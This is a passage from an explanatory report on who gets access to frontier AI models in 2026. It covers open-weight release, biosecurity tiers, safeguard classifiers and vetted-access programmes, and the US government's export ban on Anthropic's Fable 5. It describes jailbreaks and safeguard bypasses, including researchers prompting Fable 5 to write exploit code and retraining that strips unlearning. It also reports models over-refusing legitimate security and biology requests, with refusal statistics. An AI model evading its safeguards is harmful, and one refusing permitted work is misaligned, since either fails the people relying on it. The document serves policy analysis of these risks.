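The example also leaves out differences in the value of fixes. Fixing a flaw might prevent hundreds of millions of dollars in losses if it is in a payment system, or none if no criminal would have exploited it. A published fix also protects only the people who install it. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that publishing a fix can even shorten the head start, because it reveals the flaw to attackers while most users are still waiting for the update. For a developer holding back a model like Mythos, paying maintainers to write patches and getting updates to users faster may therefore do more good than withholding the model for another month.

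### Why biology is different

A software company can sometimes send a repair to millions of computers within days, but nobody can update human immune systems that way. The defences that Bengio and colleagues list against engineered pathogens include better disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, some of which take years to develop or build. A head start of a few months would be long enough to improve DNA screening at some suppliers but far too short to develop and distribute a new drug.

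In biology, the possible harm is larger and harder to repair than in cybersecurity, which strengthens the case for withholding a model that could help cause it. But a single developer that holds back its model gains only a few months before an open one catches up, and defenders cannot do much in that time. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it. A restriction makes most sense if several developers adopt it, or if the delay is long enough to learn something that would change the decision.

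Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so waiting is useful even before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous, provided someone is testing it in the meantime. After publication, hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down a harmful version, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to casual misuse. But a takedown does not remove the copies people have already saved, and the developer cannot make those people install a safer update.

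Many specialised biological tools are already past that point. These models are trained on biological data, and scientists use them for tasks such as designing proteins. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and found that 61.5% of this group were fully open source. The second figure is a share of a small group, not of all biological tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that the study identified 1,107 tools and assessed 57 of them in detail, so about 13 had high potential for misuse, and eight of those were fully open source.

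According to Bengio and colleagues, tools were placed in that group partly because they were accessible, so it is not surprising that many were open. It is more informative that the study found no correlation between how easily people could obtain a tool and how useful it would be for causing harm. Developers do not seem to have been holding back the more dangerous tools. Bengio and colleagues also cite a separate survey that found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological tools, or about 11.

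Withholding a chatbot does not recall these tools, but it may affect who can use them. General-purpose models can now operate specialised software from instructions in ordinary language, so a novice could need much less training. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much difference this makes.

Developers can also remove some of the danger before they publish a model by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. The model then never learns the material, so an attacker cannot simply restore it. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which filtering did so without weakening the model on unrelated tasks. An attacker can still supply the missing information in a prompt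 or connect the model to a search tool, but filtering offers an alternative to withholding a whole model because of one dangerous subject. "Unlearning", which tries to suppress knowledge after training, has been less effective. Tse and colleagues report that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods.

### Restriction or resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the marginal-risk test, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should concentrate on resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) rather than on stopping powerful models from spreading. They think limits on access will become harder to enforce as models get cheaper to build. They also argue that such limits concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one company's protections fail.

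Unlike restriction, resilience works whatever model the attacker uses. A DNA supplier that refuses to make part of a dangerous virus stops the customer whether they used a closed model, a stolen one or none at all. But resilience costs money, and the people who benefit are often not the ones who pay. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested. They found funding commitments from industry-linked initiatives in the tens of millions of dollars, which is small compared with the cost of replacing old hospital computers or building vaccine factories.

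Restricting access and building resilience conflict mainly when a government treats restriction as a permanent solution. A temporary restriction can allow time to build resilience, as Project Glasswing was meant to do. For biological and chemical security, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aims both to keep dangerous abilities from novices and to shift the balance towards defence. A regulator that restricts access should therefore be able to name the defence it is waiting for and say who is paying for it, because otherwise the restriction only postpones the harm.

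### Tiered rules for open weights

Governments can also apply stricter rules only to the open-weight models that pose the most danger. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. It would make little sense to test a model that runs on a phone as thoroughly as one that needs a data centre.

Tse and colleagues propose three tiers. A developer can publish the weights of a "green" model, whose risks remain acceptable even if someone removes its safeguards or retrains it for harm. A "yellow" model calls for staged release or vetted access while evaluation continues. If a model crosses a "red" line, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, the developer suspends the release. The thresholds are lower than for closed models because one skilled team can strip the safeguards from an open model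 and share the result with people who lack the skill to do it. The thresholds also depend on society's defences, so the same model might be safe to publish in a country with good DNA screening and unsafe in one without it. That makes sense in principle, but people in any country can download published weights, so the country with the weakest defences may matter most.

Z.ai co-wrote this proposal, so it has a commercial interest in where the lines are drawn. It has also tried staged release itself. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 while it finished its safety work. Z.ai had vetted security partners test the model first, then opened it to the wider public, and published the weights last. By mid-October it was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's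 cyber index, and two weeks later Epoch AI published the Firefox attacks. The delay may have given the partners time to prepare, but the published model could still carry out attacks.

Tse and colleagues want the amount of scrutiny to depend partly on how an open model compares with the best closed ones, with the lightest checks for models well below the frontier. This follows from marginal risk, because a model that trails far behind adds little to what attackers can already do. But as the frontier advances, a model that needed the strictest checks in 2026 could qualify for the lightest a few years later without becoming any less dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review the cumulative trend. Fixed limits on what a model can do, such as how much it helps a novice in a laboratory, would be a firmer safeguard.

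National rules are also less effective when other countries release strong open models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. By Raschka's figures, removing every American open-weight model would not have lengthened the overall lag in December, since the best open model was Chinese and nearly three months ahead of the best American one. A ban would add delay only if an American developer were about to publish a model stronger than any already available to download.

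## How do safeguards and vetted access separate harmful from legitimate use?

A developer can keep a model's dangerous functions from people who would misuse them and still sell the rest of the model. It can use safeguards that screen requests by their content, whoever the user is. It can also offer vetted access, which relaxes those safeguards for users who pass a screening. Anthropic and OpenAI do both, because a hospital's security team and a criminal attacking the hospital may type the same question.

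### Where to set the threshold

Many safeguards rely on a classifier, a smaller AI model that reads the exchange between the user and the main model and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold set by the developer, the system blocks the answer or hands the request to a weaker model. Screening every exchange thoroughly takes a lot of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that reduces this load for Anthropic's models. A classifier that needs little computation reads all the traffic and passes anything suspicious, about a tenth of the total in one version, to a more accurate classifier that makes the decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) examines a similar arrangement for Google's models.

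Some legitimate requests look more dangerous than some malicious ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Suppose users send a model 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and the developer can choose between two settings.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious requests stopped** | 900 (90%) | 990 (99%) |
| **Missed misuses** | 100 | 10 |
| **False refusals** | 9,990 (1%) | 49,950 (5%) |

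The strict setting stops 90 more malicious requests than the lenient one but blocks 39,960 more legitimate ones, which is 444 false refusals for each additional malicious request stopped. The lenient setting stops 900 malicious requests, with about 11 false refusals for each. Because malicious requests are so rare, most blocked requests are legitimate under either setting (about 92% under the lenient one and 98% under the strict one).

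Whether stopping one malicious request justifies 444 false refusals depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a false refusal wastes $2 of a programmer's time, the strict setting is worthwhile when stopping a malicious request prevents more than $888 of harm on average. Stopping a fraudulent email that any free model would write prevents almost none. But if a request about a pathogen has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to an outbreak that costs $10 billion, stopping it prevents $10,000 of harm on average, and the strict setting is well worthwhile. The weakness of this argument is the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can estimate with any confidence.

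The case for the strict setting is stronger when attackers keep trying. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one request past the lenient setting, but only about a 10% chance with the strict one. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure and developers can close the accounts of people who keep trying. But false refusals repeatedly affect the same people. A novelist may never get one, while a security analyst may get several a day and give up on the model.

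Developers can also start by deciding how many false refusals they will tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in a test set while keeping extra false refusals below fixed limits. The limit for one collection of ordinary conversations was half a percentage point.

A better classifier eases the trade-off between blocking harmful use and allowing legitimate use. The 2025 system raised the refusal rate on a sample of live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 more refusals per million conversations. Its successor flagged only 0.05% of traffic, or about 500 conversations per million, and was also harder for paid testers to defeat. But both systems were built to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary users ask about. Cybersecurity is harder because many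 professionals regularly ask about attacks for legitimate reasons.

### The safety margin in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked many requests that it believed were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these requests a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so if the classifier slightly underestimates the risk of a harmful request, the request will still usually be blocked. Anthropic made the margin larger than in any of its earlier launches. It expected the false refusals to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

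In July Anthropic published the categories its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| **High-risk dual use** | Writing working attacks, authorised break-in tests | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| **Low-risk dual use** | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
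| **Benign** | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Marginal risk determines how some tasks are classified. Finding a flaw counts as low-risk if other widely available models could also find it, and high-risk if they would miss it. The classifier therefore needs updating as those models improve, or it will keep refusing work that no longer gives an attacker any advantage.

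Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more, so outsiders cannot calculate the effect on legitimate users as in the example above.

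The new classifier probably added little protection, and it may have done more to reassure officials than to prevent attacks. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same flaws. If so, the classifier interrupted programmers more often while barely hindering attackers.

Anthropic set an even wider safety margin for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. It had judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

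*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, found that Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions. It blocked all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. The percentages mean little because the test had so few questions and Anthropic could change the classifier at any time, but the results suggest that the first classifier was reacting to biology in general.

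In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could now ask about symptoms or laboratory results, while questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Fable 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of its coding tool could expect around 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards. Part of that drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the public model look for software flaws.

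These figures cover only one side of the trade-off between false refusals and missed harmful requests. A developer can reduce false refusals by 85% with a better classifier or by loosening the threshold, and a user cannot tell which it did. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. But a regulator cannot tell how much of the improvement came from weaker safeguards without knowing the share of harmful requests missed before and after the change. A useful disclosure rule would require both error rates, measured on the same test set.

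### How serious is a bypass?

Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model's safeguards fully resistant to bypasses, which developers call jailbreaks. If every model has some, the discovery of one is a poor reason by itself to withdraw a model, and officials need a way to tell a nuisance from an emergency. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The version that Anthropic published in July scores a bypass on four criteria:

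- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The combined score gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. A bypass with no capability gain stays at level 0, however easy or widely known it is.

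Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same bypass would score zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The Amazon technique would presumably score at or near zero, if Anthropic's tests of other models were right.

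That result favors Anthropic, which helped write the scale and ran the tests, so an outside body such as CAISI would be a better judge of capability gain. The scale also has the same weakness as other measures of marginal risk, since a bypass's score can fall to zero just because free models have caught up.

### Checking the person as well as the request

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 legitimate requests for AI help from an American competition in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, but 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests to strengthen a system against attack. The researchers counted vague answers as refusals, and the models dated from 2024, so these rates are not current. But in August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI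 gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* that many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across frontier models.

The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claim from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the wording itself probably made a difference. They suggest that models learn to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers often make them. This is reasonable, since anyone can type that they work in security, and it means a developer has to verify the claim outside the conversation.

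Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares vetted access to the identity checks banks use against money laundering and suggests that applicants submit a statement of intended use for review. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes blocking dual-use cyber requests for most users and allowing them for authenticated researchers, with extra logging and monitoring.

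Vetting helps because it reduces the share of requests that are malicious. If that share falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the strict setting in the earlier example produces about 4,444 extra false refusals for every extra malicious request it stops. A developer then has good reason to use the lenient setting for approved users. But these users can also do more with the model, so approving the wrong person may cause serious harm. Monitoring gives the developer a chance to notice the mistake and close the account.

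Anthropic picked the first participants in Project Glasswing itself, and in June 2026 it added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose the first few hundred users, because it puts the model where a repair protects the most people, but it cannot serve everyone who needs help. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

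Anthropic grants wider access through the three-tier scheme that Reuters described, and its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the checks. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration number and describe their security work. Those that want to carry out authorised attacks must also provide evidence such as an accreditation or an earlier test report, and can have no more than 75 approved users. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and physical damage. It generally keeps users' data to look for misuse.

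OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work, and Red adds models trained specifically for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The ordinary model completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access 2.0%, and the Red model 95.0%. For offensive research, Blue access is therefore hardly different from no approval, though the test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence.

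Vetting can make the same two kinds of error as a classifier, admitting people who will misuse the system and rejecting legitimate users. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Approved accounts are also attractive targets for theft. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a rule requiring individual members to sign in with a physical security key as well as pass an identity check.

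### Who is left out

Independent researchers can join only the lowest tier of either programme, with a few exceptions at OpenAI. The restriction matters more for the newest models, because OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra even for people with Blue access and accepts only organisations for Red. A researcher who has found serious flaws for years may therefore have less freedom with the model than a new employee on a large company's testing team. One reason is that a company can supervise its staff and has more to lose if one of them misuses the model. But independent researchers find flaws that companies miss, and the rule excludes them because they work alone, however strong their record is.

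Small firms struggle more with paperwork than with the formal rules. A testing firm without recognised accreditation or a similar public credential can still join Anthropic's middle tier if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can show recent work. A good two-person firm founded six months ago without such a credential would have to wait. Anthropic aimed to answer these applications within two weeks, but said high demand was causing delays.

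Applicants abroad face obstacles that better evidence cannot remove. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can neither overturn nor explain a failed identity check. An October version of Anthropic's rules says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and whether someone could compel the applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It released Mythos 5.1 in September, at first only to American organisations. A hospital in Nairobi might have to wait longer than one in Boston for the best tool to check the same vulnerable software.

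Biologists have had even fewer options. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is limited to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, so it excludes scientists who work independently.

Developers can reduce these losses by sharing a model's results instead of giving direct access to it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a separate product, and offered $35 million in credits for open-source security. Under the company's Cyber Verification Program, an approved security firm can also apply to use the model on a client's behalf. The client receives a finished report but never uses the model directly. A small hospital may find a report with suggested repairs more useful than direct access, since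 it may have nobody on staff who could use the model well. Researchers who want to study the model itself would still need direct access.

### Deciding access in advance

Kembery and Reed (2024) argue in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* that developers decide who gets which kind of access in an ad hoc and opaque way. For example, OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not define a trusted party. Kembery and Reed propose an Access Assessment Matrix, a grid of access styles and user groups. The styles might range from a chat page, through fine-tuning (further training to adapt the model), to inspecting or changing the weights. The groups might include the public, research organisations, governments and AI safety institutes.

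For each combination of group and type of access, the developer would test what the model can do with that access and assess the group's skills, resources and likely aims. A university laboratory might qualify to fine-tune a model on the developer's servers but not to download the weights. If the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest a period of closely monitored use before the decision. The developer would also commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking each type of access.

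The grid makes gaps and inconsistencies easier to see, but filling it in requires the same uncertain estimates of harm as setting a classifier's threshold. Its most useful part is probably the advance commitment. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published tables of tiers that resemble a simple version of the grid, along with what applicants must show. An independent researcher can find out which tier is closed, but the programme pages do not state what evidence would lead either company to open a higher tier to individuals.

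## What happened when the US government began deciding who could use new models?

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves who could use their newest models. During that summer, the federal government took over part of the decision. Congress passed no law giving it that power, and officials kept most of their criteria secret.

### From a voluntary preview to a ban

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already feuding when the company limited Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In March a federal judge blocked parts of that designation, and the government appealed.

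Mythos also made officials want to see such models early. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by 5 May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its abilities and the White House was considering an executive order. A May draft gave officials up to 90 days to preview a model, while some in the industry pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). Trump rejected that draft and signed a version allowing 30 days on 2 June.

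*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models". The NSA handles electronic eavesdropping and government cybersecurity. Its director relies on a classified test of cyber abilities, so the order would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology. Developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also volunteer to choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly does not require developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

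On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. Three days later, at 1:15 p.m., officials called the company and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both. Anthropic asked what the problem was. At 5:21 p.m. the government imposed export controls, limits on what American companies may supply to foreigners. This account comes from *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a *New York Times* story in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*.

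In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any other country or to anyone who was not a US citizen, and threatened criminal penalties. The Biden administration had restricted exports of some models' weights, but Lutnick's order restricted the use of a hosted service, even by foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

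On 26 June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### Did the evidence justify the ban?

The government cited national security and the danger that hostile users would get around Fable 5's safeguards. Its concern followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

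David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem and that he had refused. A person briefed on the conversations told the *Times* that Anthropic had been happy to discuss it. Both accounts could be true. Bove cites a report that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, and he could have done that while offering to talk.

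Anthropic repeated the Amazon work on other models. Many less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, even Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models. If these tests are right, the technique added almost no risk, because a foreign attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with Kimi.

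Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others reached similar conclusions. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that several officials considered an Amazon document misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same worrying abilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the research, said it did not describe a jailbreak. The Commerce Department had also run its own tests of Fable 5 and found no significant concerns, according to people briefed on the discussions.

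A better argument for the ban than the Amazon report is that a narrow bypass found within three days might have been an early sign of a much broader one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic itself predicted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that someone would eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. But testers had spent thousands of hours looking for one in Fable 5 without success. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

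Even if officials feared a broader bypass, the ban was a poor way to prevent harm from one. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so barring foreigners would not have contained it. The ban also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had fewer safeguards and didn't need a jailbreak. The NSA was one of the affected users, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout the ban.

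The government has not published a technical case for the ban. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described their evidence to the company only orally. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the White House. Officials may have had intelligence they could not share, but the ban looks poorly justified on the public evidence.

The terms that ended it do little to change that view. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique, which addressed the stated problem. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside official testers, computing time for joint research and quick warning of serious jailbreaks. Some of these promises extended work the company was already doing. None of them was needed to repair Fable 5, so they look more like concessions made to reach a settlement.

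### Requests that are hard to refuse

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked it to do so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI said it didn't want such reviews to become the long-term default, but that a short preview was the best way to reach a wide release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved the wide release.

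*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, notes that OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. We can't know whether OpenAI would have agreed anyway, but it could hardly treat the request as optional after watching a competitor lose its main product in an afternoon.

In July, CNBC reported that a new federal programme called Gold Eagle would approve which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The June order had described developers and officials choosing partners together, which would give the government a weaker role than approving each list. CNBC relied on two unnamed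 people, so the extent of the government's control remains uncertain. Anthropic has confirmed part of the government's role, in that the two jointly vet members of the company's least restricted cybersecurity tier.

On 4 August officials met the leading developers at the White House to agree on the voluntary framework the June order had called for. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

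### Secret criteria and private bargains

A developer can ask the government whether the model it is building is covered, but if it does not know the threshold, it cannot plan a release around the answer. This is especially hard for small companies, which were not at the August meeting and cannot spare staff for weeks of talks with officials.

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. The signatories included groups that rarely agree, such as the consumer advocates Public Citizen and the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They argued that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and disadvantage open-source developers. They also wanted members of Congress to see the framework before writing their own. They accepted that officials might have to keep some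 parts confidential.

RUSI points out that the EU AI Office's powers are publicly documented. They come from Article 91 of the AI Act, which covers documents and information, and Article 92, which covers evaluations and lets the office appoint independent experts to carry them out.

| | US order of June 2026 | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 |
|---|---|---|
| **Basis** | Executive order with voluntary participation | Statute |
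| **Which models** | Those above a classified cyber threshold | General-purpose models, as the Act defines them |
| **What officials can do** | Preview a model for up to 30 days and help choose its first users | Demand information and carry out evaluations |
| **What outsiders can read** | The order, but not the threshold or the August framework | The powers and the conditions for using them |

A developer that disagrees with the AI Office can at least cite the law. But published powers do not guarantee good access. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is also their regulator, and that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. The two articles also give the office no power over who a developer's customers are, and that power is the most unusual part of the American system.

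Without a common standard, each company has to negotiate its own terms. RUSI warns that this leaves developers exposed to pressure, especially any that the government has already labelled a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had another reason to settle in June, because it had filed to sell shares to the public. Bove suggests that open hostility with the administration, and the chance of officials switching off its models again, could have threatened the sale. A company that the government treats as a trusted partner can also find it easier to win contracts, so some developers may welcome a process that shuts out their competitors.

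The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use such control for political ends. For example, officials could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee. Evidence on whether the June ban was politically motivated is mixed. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in February, and the ban affected no other developer. But the government also delayed GPT-5.6, even though it was on much better terms with that model's developer, and some officials were trying to complete a contract between Anthropic and the NSA. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate.

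### The case for acting quickly and quietly

Defenders of the government's role can fairly say that Congress works too slowly. If officials learn that criminals can use a public model to break into hospitals, they may have only hours to act. This is a good reason for an emergency power, but not for keeping their reasons secret once the emergency is over. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote to overturn the decision. Under such a law, Lutnick could still have acted on 12 June, but he would have had to defend the ban before a judge.

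Some secrecy is also sensible. Publishing a working bypass would help attackers, and publishing the exact tests would help developers cheat. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, says in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that companies could "game" the benchmarks. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long a review may take, what kinds of ability trigger one and how a developer can appeal.

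Developers had also asked for federal rules. On 10 June, two days before the ban, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on an essay in which Amodei argued that the release of models that failed high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". A company that asks for the government to have this power must expect some decisions to go against it. Anthropic replied that it wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts, and that the June ban met none of these conditions. It also warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost every new release in the industry, because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to them. That warning is plausible, and it applies to a future statute as much as to Lutnick's letter.

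### Dependence on American models

The June ban showed governments and companies outside the United States that they could lose a model overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. It also contradicted American trade policy. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) noted that a programme Trump created in July 2025 was supposed to sell complete AI systems to allies and speed up their export licences. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, called it absurd that American companies could export AI chips to China while Canadians living permanently in the United States could not use the leading American models.

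On 2 July, two days after the controls ended, the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House argued in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that the changes of direction undercut global efforts to govern AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, expected that foreign frustration with American companies and the US government would make exports harder. By the end of June, even Sacks, who had criticised Anthropic's release as reckless, was warning that the US could lose the race with China if it restricted access to the best American models.

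Several governments were already supporting alternatives. RUSI lists an EU package on technological sovereignty, a British consortium that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the Latin American model Latam-GPT. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ban gave supporters of these projects a much better argument, though at least one project predated it. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT in February.

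A country that wants protection from another ban can download an open model instead of training a frontier model itself. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off the downloaded model, though it will trail the best closed ones by some months. A tax office might hardly notice the gap, but a cyber-defence agency would, because it may face attackers with newer models. A sensible precaution for that agency would be to use the American model and keep an open one ready to replace it.

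Contracts offer less protection. After an earlier trade dispute, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. A lawsuit might eventually restore a service, but the customer would need an alternative in the meantime. Anthropic obeyed the June ban the same day, although it called the ban a misunderstanding.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Unlike the August framework, the Accord is public. It deals mainly with how companies check their own work and leaves open who may use their models.

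The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. A company that misses a date faces no penalty, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). The auditors will start work before the standards exist, and the companies they inspect will pay them. Still, outside auditors would give the government evidence about a model's safeguards from someone other than the developer or its competitors, which it lacked in June.

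### Anthropic's pause on general release

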